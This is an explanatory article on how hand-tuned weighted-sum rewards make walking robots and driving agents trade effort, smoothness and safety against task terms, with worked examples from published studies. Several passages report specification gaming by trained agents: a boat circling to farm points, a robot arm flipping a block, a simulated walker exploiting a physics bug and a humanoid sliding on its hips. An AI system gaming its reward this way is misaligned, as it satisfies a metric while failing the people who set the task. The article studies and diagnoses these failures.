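# How robots and self-driving agents trade off the terms of hand-tuned reward functions

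## Rewards built as weighted sums, and the exchange rates they set

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An agent, such as the controller of a walking robot or a simulated car, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts learns to favour actions that bring more reward. For a robot, the reward usually combines several measurements, such as how closely it follows a commanded speed, how hard its motors work, how roughly it moves, and whether it has hit anything. Engineers multiply each measurement by a weight they choose and add up the results. The weights determine how much worse the agent can do on one measurement, in exchange for doing better on another, and still receive the same total reward. Trained agents often make trade-offs their designers did not intend.

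### Policy, return and the weighted sum

The agent learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action from what the agent observes. A walking policy might take in joint angles and body velocity fifty times a second and output a target position for every joint. Training runs in episodes, which end at a time limit or at a failure such as a fall. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the training algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average return.

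Most algorithms also discount later rewards, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If the agent makes fifty decisions a second, a reward one second away counts for about 61 per cent as much as an immediate one when γ = 0.99, and about 22 per cent as much when γ = 0.97.

Everything the designer cares about has to pass through that single number. For driving, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and a range of effects on people outside the car. A designer must find a measure for each and then combine the measures. The usual way is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarization:

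r = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

Each reward term rᵢ measures one thing and is multiplied by its weight wᵢ before the terms are added together. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, describe adding weighted terms as a common approach for legged robots. Some researchers multiply the terms together instead. There are no general rules for choosing the terms, so the survey offers none.

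The task reward consists of the terms that reward doing the job. Penalty terms are negative and discourage things like effort or collisions. Designers also add shaping rewards, which guide learning but don't measure an outcome anyone wants.

### The reward of a walking robot

Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) give a complete example in *Bridging the Gap*. They wanted Soft Actor-Critic, which reuses stored experience, to match Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard choice for legged robots. To keep the test strict, they left the reward functions as engineers had originally designed them for PPO. The reward function below trains three small four-legged Unitree robots, the A1, Go1 and Go2, to follow velocity commands over rough ground.

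| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal velocity | Closeness to the commanded velocity, from 0 to 1 | 1.5 |
| Turning rate | Closeness to the commanded rate, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Vertical velocity | Square of the body's up-and-down velocity | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch rate | Square of the body's rocking velocity | −0.05 |
| Joint torque | Sum of squared motor torques | −0.0002 |
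| Joint acceleration | Sum of squared joint accelerations | −0.00000025 |
| Action rate | Squared change in the policy's output since the last step | −0.01 |
| Feet air time | Time the feet spend off the ground | 0.01 |

The first two rows are the task reward. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) gave reasons for the other terms in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained the larger ANYmal robot with nearly the same terms. They penalised vertical velocity and rocking because the robot had not been commanded to move along those axes. They penalised torque, acceleration and changes of target to get smoother, more natural movement. They included the air-time term to encourage longer steps, which look better. This term is the closest in the table to a shaping reward.

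The two tracking terms use a tracking kernel, a bell-shaped function of the error e:

exp(−e²/σ²), with σ = 0.5

The velocity-tracking reward equals 1 when the robot matches the commanded velocity, 0.96 at an error of 0.1 m/s, 0.37 at 0.5 m/s and 0.02 at 1 m/s. Designers like such functions because they are bounded, which keeps training stable, but the curve is almost flat near zero error.

The largest penalty weight in the table is eight million times the smallest, mostly because the terms have different units and are squared. Suppose a joint's speed changes by 2 radians per second within one step of 0.02 seconds. Its acceleration is 100 rad/s², which squares to 10,000, and twelve such joints total 120,000. Multiplying by the smallest weight gives a penalty of 0.03. A body bouncing at 0.17 m/s has a squared velocity of only 0.03, but the largest weight, −2.0, gives it a penalty of similar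 size, 0.06.

The same reasoning probably explains why the torque weight in Sabatini and colleagues' reward for ANYmal is twenty times smaller than for the Unitree machines. ANYmal weighs about four times as much as the A1, so its motors must produce torques several times larger, and a torque 4.5 times larger has a square about twenty times larger.

### A driving reward beside it

Driving rewards are also built as weighted sums. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examined about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and found that collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the lane centre were among the most common terms.

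In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, in traffic where the same policy controls all the moving cars. To vary the drivers, they drew most of the reward weights at random for each car and gave the policy those weights as inputs. For testing, they set the weights to the largest values used in training, which gives the following amounts.

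| Term | When it applies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | On reaching a waypoint | +0.25 |
| Collision with a vehicle | On impact at v m/s | −(1 + 0.1v) |
| Collision with the road border | On impact at v m/s | −(1 + 0.1v) |
| Red light | On crossing the line | −1 |
| Comfort | Each 0.1 s step with acceleration above 3 m/s² | −0.01 |
| Lane centring | Each step | 0.0026 less at one metre off centre than at the centre |
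| Alignment | Each step | +0.00006 when aligned with the lane, −0.025 when facing backwards |
| Movement | Each step at 2.5 m/s or more, along the lane | +0.00025 |

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) has a similar list but adds a penalty of 0.1 for exceeding a speed limit and another of 0.1 whenever the time to a collision falls below a threshold. In the Unitree table, every term applies at every step. The driving table mixes per-step terms with terms for one-off events, so its weights are harder to compare at a glance.

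### Exchange rates

In a weighted sum, a gain on any term can make up for a loss on any other. The exchange rate between two terms is how much of one must be lost to offset a one-unit gain in the other and keep the sum unchanged. For the raw terms, this is the ratio of their weights. Converting it to quantities an engineer can picture, such as metres per second or newton-metres, takes a little arithmetic.

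When a Go2 walks 0.1 m/s slower than commanded, the kernel gives exp(−0.1²/0.5²) = exp(−0.04) ≈ 0.961, so the robot forgoes 1.5 × 0.039 ≈ 0.059 of reward at each step. The vertical penalty is 2.0v², which reaches 0.059 at v ≈ 0.17 m/s. Walking 0.1 m/s too slowly is therefore as bad, under this reward, as bouncing at about 0.17 m/s. If a policy can remove the speed error by bouncing a little less than that, its return goes up. This equivalence follows from the two weights and the width of the kernel, and no designer chose it explicitly.

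The 0.059 also equals the penalty for rocking at about 1.1 rad/s, or for a torque of about 5 newton-metres at each of the twelve joints.

These exchange rates change with the robot's state because squared terms and kernels are nonlinear. The first 0.17 m/s of bounce lowers the reward by 0.059, and increasing the bounce from 0.17 to 0.24 m/s lowers it by about as much again. A speed error of 1 m/s lowers the reward by 1.47, and an error of 2 m/s lowers it hardly any more, because the tracking term contributes at most 1.5.

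Other published rewards set quite different exchange rates between speed error and bouncing. With Rudin and colleagues' 2021 weights, a speed error of 0.1 m/s lowers the reward as much as a vertical velocity of 0.10 m/s. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) trained a Go2 that carries a robotic arm and has to stay upright when a motor fails. Its vertical-velocity weight is −0.02, compared with −2.0 in Sabatini and colleagues' reward, and by its printed formula a speed error of 0.1 m/s lowers the reward as much as a vertical velocity of about 2.7 m/s. That is sixteen times the rate in the table above, for the same model of robot. However, *FT-WBC* also heavily penalizes poor foot placement, low foot clearance and unwanted tilt, which may well restrain bouncing too. An exchange rate calculated from two weights holds only if the other reward terms stay constant.

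Designers sometimes explain their priorities. In *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the penalty is 200 for a collision and 1 for each step outside the lane. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) keeps those weights and explains that the collision penalty is large enough that the car can leave its lane to avoid a crash. But the weights also make one collision as bad as 200 steps outside the lane, a ratio that ranking collisions as worse would not determine.

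Knox and colleagues point out that trades between things the designer truly values can raise the overall result. For example, a correctly weighted fuel cost should have a negligible effect on how often a car crashes, because the benefit of avoiding a crash far outweighs the fuel saving. This argument depends heavily on the weight being correct. They are much warier of shaping rewards, since an agent can increase those while the overall result gets worse.

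### Why a weight alone does not show a term's influence

The largest weight in a reward table doesn't necessarily belong to the most important term, because the size of a weight depends on the units of its term. The original reward in *CARLA* (2017) measured distance towards the goal in kilometres. Knox and colleagues restate the distance term in metres, with a weight of 1. In kilometres, the same term needs a weight of 1,000 to produce the same behaviour.

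The typical size of a quantity matters too, and it can change with the surroundings. Rudin and colleagues trained one policy with the same rewards on all terrains, including stairs with steps 0.3 m deep and up to 0.2 m high. A robot that climbs the steepest stairs at 0.6 m/s must rise at 0.4 m/s. If it keeps its body level, the penalty on vertical velocity cancels 64% of the reward for perfect velocity tracking. The term discourages bouncing on flat ground, but at the same weight it also penalizes climbing on stairs.

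The exchange rate between two terms also depends on how often each applies. In the CARLA reward from *Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026), the collision weight is −500, by far the largest number in the formula. The penalty for drifting sideways from the reference path has a weight of −10 on the squared distance in metres, up to a cap, but it applies at every step, twenty times a second. An agent one metre off the path loses 200 points a second, so after two and a half seconds it has lost as much as the collision penalty. A crash also ends the episode, which cuts off all later rewards and penalties, so its full effect on the total reward depends on what would have followed. The Tartu reward has milder examples, such as a 40-second episode spent one metre off the lane centre, which loses about as much reward as running one red light.

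Changing the time step changes the balance between per-step and one-time penalties. Doubling the number of steps per second doubles the total of each per-step penalty over a given time, but not the one-time penalties. Rudin and colleagues multiply their weights by the duration of a step, which removes this effect for terms that apply continuously.

Longer episodes have a similar effect. Khanzada and Kwon give a one-time reward of 200 for reaching the goal and subtract 1 per step for each metre per second of deviation from a target speed of 5 m/s. An agent that drives 1 m/s too slowly for 200 steps accumulates a penalty equal to the goal reward. Over the longest permitted episode, 2,000 steps, the penalty is ten times as large.

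Discounting can change an exchange rate even when every weight stays the same. Sabatini and colleagues' reward table for Unitree's humanoid robot H1 lists 2.0 per step for perfect tracking and a one-off penalty of 200 for a failure that ends the episode. Without discounting, the penalty cancels the reward for 100 steps, or two seconds, of perfect tracking. With a discount factor γ, perfect tracking forever is worth 2.0/(1 − γ). That is 200 for PPO, which ran with γ = 0.99, and about 67 for Soft Actor-Critic, which ran with γ = 0.97. Relative to that total, the penalty is three times as large under Soft Actor-Critic as under PPO.

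## Telling a bad trade-off from a missing term and from stalled learning

Designers want some of the trades that a weighted sum encourages, such as a robot using more torque to avoid a fall. Other trades leave one term at a value the designer would reject. An agent can also behave badly because the reward has no term for the behaviour, or because training stopped short of the best policy. These problems need different repairs, and changing the weights helps with only some of them.

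### What counts as a sacrificed term

A sacrificed term is a reward term on which the trained agent does worse than the designer would accept, in exchange for gains on other terms.

To apply the definition, compare two behaviours over a whole episode. Let B be the observed behaviour, and let C be the closest behaviour to B in which the term reaches an acceptable level. L is the reward that B loses on this term compared with C, and G is the reward that B gains on all the other terms together. The term is sacrificed if its level in B is unacceptable and G is positive. The difference in return is then

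return(B) − return(C) = G − L

Suppose the Go2 robot trained with Sabatini and colleagues' reward bounces at 0.15 m/s, and can stop bouncing only by walking 0.1 m/s slower than commanded. The penalty for bouncing, L, is 2.0 × 0.15² = 0.045 per step. Keeping to the commanded speed adds 0.059 per step compared with slowing down, which is G. The total reward is therefore 0.014 per step higher with bouncing. If the robot carries nothing, the designer may be happy with that. If it carries a camera and the pictures come out blurred, the vertical-velocity term has been sacrificed. The numbers are the same in both cases because the reward function doesn't specify how much bouncing the designer will accept.

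A term can also get worse in a good trade, as when a car burns more fuel to avoid a crash.

### Why shaping rewards are different

Nobody can defend a gain in shaping reward that way, because an agent that collects more of it by giving up some of a wanted outcome has made things worse.

In an early example from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. According to their account, quoted in University of Toronto lecture slides, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. The slides give a simpler version in which every step subtracts 1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step in the right direction adds an extra 3. A step forward then gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so each pair gains 1. Without discounting,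 an agent that circles for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards that are not potential-based. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), such as its closeness to the goal, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Without discounting (γ = 1), these extra rewards sum to zero over any path that returns to its starting state, so the agent gets no extra reward for going in circles.

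Even a small shaping reward can do severe damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies an example with three states. In the ordinary state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. The agent then reaches a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can move to a goal state with reward M, after which it returns to the ordinary state.

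With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a round trip lasts about 102 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. If the designer tries to help by giving the stepping stone a reward of 1 instead of −1, the round trip averages 0.21 per step, but an agent that stays on the stepping stone collects 1 per step. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small share of a state's future value into its reward leads to this outcome if M is large enough and ε small enough. They expect similar trouble in other settings where the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay at the means indefinitely.

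It isn't always obvious which terms are only means to an end. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) suggests listing the objectives and repeatedly asking why each one matters until the answers are things people want for their own sake. Avoiding tolls becomes minimising cost, and driving smoothly becomes minimising passenger discomfort. For a walking robot, the same questions about a torque penalty might lead to energy use, motor wear or just a natural-looking gait, so whether a term belongs to the true reward or the shaping reward may depend on the designer.

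In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends first writing a complete reward function without shaping, then adding any shaping as a separate function. Engineers can then plot both the shaped return and the true, unshaped return during training. If the shaped return climbs while the true return falls, the agent is gaining shaping reward at the expense of the outcomes engineers want.

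### Four causes of the same bad behaviour

An unacceptable level on one measurement can have at least four causes, which differ in their effect on L, the reward the agent loses by behaving badly.

| Cause | What happens to L | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | The term measures the right thing, but its weight makes L smaller than G | Change the weight |
| Badly shaped term | The formula gives almost full reward to behaviour the designer rejects, so L is close to zero | Change the formula |
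| Missing term | Nothing in the reward measures the behaviour, so L is zero | Add a term |
| Stalled learning | L is larger than G, but training never found the better behaviour | Improve exploration or training |

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call a wrong weight "misweighting" and use separate names for rewards that measure the wrong thing and rewards that measure the right thing too narrowly.

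A badly shaped term can look sensible. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. A larger weight on this term would only have increased the reward for flipping.

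When a reward function is missing a term, the agent loses no reward by neglecting what that term would have measured. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that counts progress but ignores the passengers' experience. The agent may then accelerate hard and steer jerkily without losing any reward.

### Comparing returns

Comparing the return of the observed behaviour with that of a minimally corrected version separates stalled learning from the other causes. If the corrected behaviour has a higher return, the optimiser failed to find it. If it has a lower return, the reward function scores the bad behaviour above the corrected one, and longer training won't remove it. Knox and colleagues proposed this comparison to find loopholes in reward functions for driving.

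In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) gives an example small enough to solve exactly. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid. The reward is −0.1 for each ordinary step, +10 for reaching the goal and normally −10 for falling into a pit. Both the goal and the pits end the episode. The goal is eight steps away, the nearest pit is four steps away, and the discount factor is 0.95.

Jueng changed the pit's reward from −10 to +5. The agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs, which looks like a clear case of a bad reward. But the returns from the starting cell show otherwise:

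- Pit: 0.95³ × 5 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 4.0
- Goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.4

With a pit reward of +5, the goal was still the better choice, but the agent kept falling into the nearby pit, which ended the episode before it could discover the goal. When Jueng raised the pit's reward to +20, the agent again went to the pit in all ten runs, but this time it was right to, because the pit was worth about 16.9. Above a pit reward of 7.774, the pit is the better choice. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward.

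The comparison has to use the discount factor from training. Without discounting, the trip to the goal is worth 9.3, and the pit becomes the better choice only when its reward exceeds 9.6. A pit reward of 9 would therefore seem harmless, but with discounting, jumping in would be optimal for the agent that Jueng trained.

For larger tasks nobody can compute the best policy exactly, but a person can sometimes supply the corrected behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained in 2016 on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race. It scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, so the game's score, which served as the reward, did favour circling.

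The choice of correction can change the diagnosis. In Jueng's grid, an agent that turns away from the +5 pit and then wanders about scores less than one that jumps in. The stalled learning shows only when the jump is compared with the full trip to the goal, which scores more. Finding one acceptable behaviour with a higher return is enough to blame the optimiser. A lower return is weaker evidence against the reward, because an untried correction might score higher.

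Researchers often leave out the numbers needed for this comparison. Knox and colleagues closely examined a set of driving papers and found that most judged policies by measures other than return, so readers cannot tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from poor optimisation.

Engineers can sometimes make a similar comparison before training begins. *CriticHack* (2026) examines robots whose reward comes from a learned model that scores images, rather than from a weighted sum. The training method keeps the policy close to its starting point and makes high-scoring outcomes more common, so a type of failure becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the outcomes it competes with. The scoring model rated moving the wrong object as progress and scored it far above the average early attempt, so robots did it more often after training. They also succeeded more often,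 so an engineer watching only the success rate would have missed the increase in this failure.

### A humanoid that crept forward

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) gives one example of a badly shaped term and one of a missing term, both from a simulated humanoid 1.91 m tall and weighing 69 kg. The measurements come from a single policy, which Bora trained in four successive stages on a laptop with one random seed. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on that run.

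The humanoid crept forward when told to stand still. Its tracking kernel had the same shape and width (σ = 0.5) as the one in Sabatini and colleagues' reward. This kernel still gives 85% of the full reward at a drift of 0.2 m/s, and 99% at 0.05 m/s.

Bora's Proposition 1 explains why even a weak incentive to move can win. Let g(v) be the effect of drifting at speed v on everything else in the return. For example, the robot may find it easier to balance while stepping slightly forward than while standing still. The total is

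f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v)

The proposition states that if g has a positive slope at v = 0, then standing still does not maximise f. This is because the kernel peaks at v = 0 and is flat there, so the slope of f at that point equals the slope of g. That slope is positive, so a slight increase in speed increases f.

A larger weight on the kernel reduces the drift but can't eliminate it. With weight w, the best drift speed is roughly g′(0)σ²/(2w) when the drift is small. If the incentive to move is 0.4 per m/s and w = 1, the best speed is about 0.05 m/s. Each doubling of the weight halves that speed.

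Bora's repair was to subtract an L1 cost, λ|v|, whenever the commanded speed is zero. This cost rises in proportion to speed, starting from zero. If g′(0) is less than λ, a small drift loses more reward than it gains, so standing still is at least a local maximum. With λ = 1.5, the measured drift was 0.01 to 0.04 m/s.

Bora reports no measured value for g. The evidence that the reward favoured creeping comes from the proposition and the success of the repair, not from a direct comparison of returns. The explanation is still convincing, because the repair changed only the part of the reward that the proposition identifies as the cause.

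Other designers avoid the flat peak from the start. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) trains legged robots to copy reference motions with exp(−‖e‖/σ), which does not square the error and so comes to a point at zero error. For one robot, the velocity term has a weight of 2.5 and a scale σ of 0.75, so near zero error the reward falls by about 2.5/0.75 ≈ 3.3 per unit of error.

### A waist stuck at its limit

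Bora also removed a penalty on the humanoid's waist angle while training it on rough ground, because the settings came from a different robot that turns with its hips. The waist then twisted to its 45-degree limit and stayed there on every step.

If the reward has no term for the waist angle, the best angle depends on whatever small effect the angle has on the rest of the return. If twisting further always helps slightly, the best angle is the largest one the joint allows. A penalty of μ(q − q₀)², where q is the waist angle and q₀ its normal position, moves the best angle below that limit if the benefit of twisting has a slope smaller than 2μ(q_max − q₀). For a waist that can turn 45 degrees (0.785 radians) from q₀, the slope must be below about 1.57μ per radian.

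The problem didn't show up in the logged statistics. The twisted policy had a reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8 per cent of cases, compared with 25.7 and 5.3 per cent for the corrected policy. These rewards can't be used for the return-comparison test, because the two policies were trained with different reward terms. The test would need to score both policies with the reward that had no waist term.

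The fall rates are easier to compare, and they raise the possibility that the twist helped the robot balance. Someone who cared only about falls might prefer the twisted robot. Bora wanted a waist that could turn on command, but the reward had no term for this. The final version gives the robot a target angle of up to 0.7 radians to either side, sets that target to zero half the time, and rewards the waist for matching it.

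A third problem in the same project came from a reference pose the robot could not hold, not from the weights or a missing term. Bora wanted the robot to lift one leg and wrote the pose for it to copy. The pose respected every joint limit, but it put the robot's centre of mass 0.21 m to the side of its standing foot, so the robot would have toppled. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none produced a policy that stood on one leg. Before comparing returns, an engineer should check that the robot can physically perform the corrected behaviour.

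### A humanoid that slides on its hips

Agents can also find odd solutions without giving up any reward term, because the simulation allows something the designers had not considered. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that is supposed to walk forward as fast as possible. The simulation normally ends an episode when the torso drops below a set height. When Batra and colleagues removed this cutoff, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, gliding over the ground with its torso and hands in the air.

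The team had been using a method from their paper *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which searches for many fast gaits that differ in how often each foot touches the ground. In one jumping gait, the left foot was down 30 per cent of the time and the right foot 22 per cent. The researchers had assumed that a gait in which both feet were down almost none of the time was impossible. Because the method looks for variety as well as speed, the discovery doesn't show that sliding earns more reward than walking.

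The height cutoff saved computing time and made learning easier. It also happened to rule out sliding, so nobody had needed a reward term that required the robot to use its feet. The hip-sliding began when the cutoff was removed from the simulation, with the reward for moving forward unchanged, whereas Bora's waist problem began when a term was removed from the reward itself.

Dharna and colleagues treat flawed rewards and weaknesses in the environment as separate categories, but they acknowledge that some cases fit both. In one hide-and-seek experiment, agents escaped by running forever across an endless floor. The researchers fixed this by adding walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. Similarly, the hip-sliding humanoid could be corrected by restoring the cutoff, which would change the environment, or by penalising a low torso, which would add a missing reward term.

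Comparing returns can't show whether a bad trade-off or a missing term is at fault, since either can produce a high-scoring exploit. The comparison can also mislead when the simulator's physics are wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground by exploiting a bug. Sliding this way could earn a higher return than any gait that didn't use the bug, yet the same movement might not carry a real robot forward.

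## Effort, smoothness and gentle contact given up by legged robots and robot hands

A simulated motor doesn't overheat or wear out, so a policy can run it at full power with no loss of reward unless the reward has a term for effort. Designers therefore add penalties for effort, jerky motion and hard contact. Some trained robots still incur these penalties because the behavior earns more task reward than it loses. Others use far more force than they need and earn almost no extra reward for it, which suggests a problem with training rather than with the reward weights.

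### Why motors flip between extremes

When the reward covers only the task, policies often send the motors large commands that change sign many times a second, as Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019). Engineers call this bang-bang control. On a real robot it wastes energy, wears out parts and can cause vibrations.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain it with optimal control theory. Take a single motor whose command a lies between −1 and 1, and suppose its push affects the robot's motion in proportion to a. At each moment the best command is the one that maximises

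b·a − c(a)

Here b is the future reward gained per unit of push in the positive direction, and c(a) is the penalty for effort. The result depends on the shape of the penalty:

- With no penalty, b·a is a straight line, so the best command is always at one end: 1 if b is positive and −1 if b is negative.
- With a penalty of w|a|, the motor stays off while b is between −w and w, and runs at full power outside that range.
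- With a penalty of wa², the best command is b/(2w), so the motor can push gently. It still runs at full power whenever b is larger than 2w in either direction.

A balanced pole leans slightly left, then slightly right, and b changes sign each time. Without an effort penalty, the best response to even a tiny lean is a full-power push. A squared penalty makes these small corrections gentler, but if its weight is only 0.1, the motor still runs at full power whenever b exceeds 0.2.

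Seyde and colleagues tested policies that could choose only the minimum or maximum command for each motor, using the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies and tasks. These policies generally did about as well as the usual ones, which can choose any command in that range. The usual policies also chose mostly extreme commands on several tasks, including walking and four-legged running. Six of the eight tasks had no effort penalty in their reward, so the agents had no effort term to sacrifice on those tasks.

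Using full power is sometimes the right choice for a legged robot. In *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a four-legged robot called Raibo ran across two walls in a row. When a front foot landed on the first wall, two of the knees used about 60 newton-metres of torque, the most their motors can produce. An effort penalty large enough to prevent such high torque might also have prevented the jump to the second wall.

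### Cart-pole and humanoid experiments

Bohez and colleagues compared three ways of handling effort on three simulated tasks: swinging a pole upright and balancing it on a cart (cart-pole), making a humanoid stand, and making a humanoid walk. The first used the original rewards, which combine success with a bonus for small control signals. The second removed that bonus. The third also removed it, but had the algorithm minimise effort while keeping the average task reward at 0.9 or above, out of a maximum of 1.

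The table gives the average task reward, without the control bonus, followed by the average effort.

| Task | No effort term | Original reward | Minimum task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.885 / 1.92 | 0.895 / 0.73 | 0.891 / 0.30 |
| Humanoid standing | 0.964 / 37.2 | 0.952 / 27.5 | 0.961 / 5.6 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.953 / 26.8 | 0.957 / 29.6 | 0.869 / 21.6 |

The cart needs large forces to swing the pole up, so unnecessary effort is easier to see in the second half of each episode. In that half, the agent with no effort term used about twenty times as much effort as the agent with the original reward, and its task reward was only 0.002 higher.

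The standing humanoid's high effort is harder to explain as a trade-off. The original reward included a bonus for small control signals, yet the agent trained on it used almost five times as much effort as the agent with a minimum task reward, and stood slightly less well. The second agent's more relaxed stance, with the legs closer together, would probably also have scored higher under the original reward. If so, training had stalled, and a larger weight on effort would have addressed the wrong problem.

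In walking, effort trades off against speed, because a humanoid can save effort by slowing down. The agent required to maintain a task reward of at least 0.9 did slow down, and its average task reward over the whole episode fell just short, at 0.869. Oddly, the agent trained with the original reward used more effort than the one trained with no effort term. Bohez and colleagues suggest that the way the original reward combines effort with success may have changed which behaviour was best.

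### A Minitaur with fixed power penalties

Bohez and colleagues simulated the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors per leg, walking over rough ground. The reward was its forward speed in metres per second, minus a coefficient times its power use in watts. A collision between a leg and the body added a fixed amount to the power figure.

They tried four coefficients. In most runs they also capped the speed reward at a target, so going faster earned no extra reward. As an alternative to a fixed coefficient, they required a minimum speed and let the algorithm adjust the balance. Later work on constraints has developed this method further. Each entry below gives the average speed and power across four training runs.

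| Coefficient on power | Target 0.1 m/s | Target 0.3 m/s | Target 0.5 m/s | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.00 m/s, 36 W | 0.00 m/s, 50 W | 0.00 m/s, 61 W | 0.00 m/s, 55 W |
| 0.001 | 0.09 m/s, 104 W | 0.36 m/s, 155 W | 0.63 m/s, 251 W | 1.25 m/s, 775 W |
| 0.0003 | 0.17 m/s, 112 W | 0.46 m/s, 213 W | 0.63 m/s, 333 W | 1.24 m/s, 1,557 W |
| 0.0001 | 0.20 m/s, 245 W | 0.54 m/s, 430 W | 0.76 m/s, 808 W | 1.24 m/s, 1,656 W |
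| Minimum speed | 0.11 m/s, 127 W | 0.34 m/s, 90 W | 0.55 m/s, 143 W | – |

Without a cap, none of the four coefficients produced a moderate walk. The robot either stood still or went fast enough to reach the end of the course early.

With a power coefficient of 0.001, the fast gait earned 1.25 − 0.775 = 0.475 per step, while the 0.55 m/s walk in the bottom row would have earned 0.55 − 0.143 = 0.407. The extra speed added 0.70 to the reward, and the extra 632 watts subtracted only 0.632. A designer worried about the battery would call power a sacrificed term here.

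With a coefficient of 0.003, standing still scored 0 − 0.003 × 55 = −0.16 per step, while the same 0.55 m/s walk would have scored 0.55 − 0.003 × 143 = 0.12. The weights therefore don't explain the result, since walking would have scored higher and training didn't find it.

Even with a capped reward, most of the robots that moved went faster than the target. Bohez and colleagues suggest that the extra speed makes a robot less likely to drop briefly below the target. The robot with a minimum speed kept a smaller margin and usually used less power. It used more only at the slowest target, where it needed 127 watts and a coefficient of 0.001 gave almost the right speed at 104 watts.

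In another experiment, a single policy received a different target speed in each episode. With a coefficient of 0.001, it matched a 0.1 m/s target exactly but fell 0.1 m/s short of a 0.5 m/s target. With 0.0003, it came within 0.01 m/s of the faster target but exceeded the slower one by 0.21 m/s. The policy trained with a minimum speed stayed within 0.05 m/s of every target in its training range. At 0.6 m/s, beyond that range, it fell slightly short and used 774 watts, more than twice its power use at 0.5 m/s. It sped up mainly by lengthening its stride, which led to collisions.

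Bohez and colleagues ran only one experiment on a real robot, and it tested visibility rather than effort. A Sawyer arm held a small cube and had to move it to random positions while keeping it visible to a camera 95 per cent of the time, despite several obstacles. The algorithm learned to do this by following the edge of an obstacle and turning the wrist. The team didn't train the arm with fixed weights for comparison, so the experiment shows that the method works on hardware but not that a weighted sum would have failed.

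### A running humanoid and a tenfold penalty

Several members of the same DeepMind group studied weighted sums more directly in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020). They trained a simulated humanoid to run. Its task reward rose with speed up to 10 m/s, and its penalty was the length of the vector of motor commands. They trained policies with 100 different penalty weights between 0 and 0.15, giving the rest of the weight to the task reward.

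They compared the weighted sum with their own method, which works out a separate improvement to the policy for each objective and limits how far each improvement can move the policy. An engineer makes an objective more important by giving it a larger limit. Multiplying an objective by ten doesn't change its influence, because the algorithm rescales the objective to fit the limit.

Each trained policy is a point on a graph of task reward against penalty. The best points form a Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one objective without losing on the other. Researchers often summarise a front by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the front and a point chosen to represent a bad outcome. The weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 6.4 million and the new method reached 7.1 million, about 11 per cent more. The gap was much wider midway through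 training, when the weighted sum was at 1.1 million and the new method at 3.3 million.

How an agent estimated future rewards also affected its effort. The weighted-sum agent in the main comparison predicted task reward and penalty separately and combined the predictions. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained agents with the same range of weights to predict only the combined reward, which still included the penalty, they reached similar task rewards with twice the penalty. If a policy can perform the task as well with half the penalty under the same weights, the extra effort comes from imperfect training rather than from the weights.

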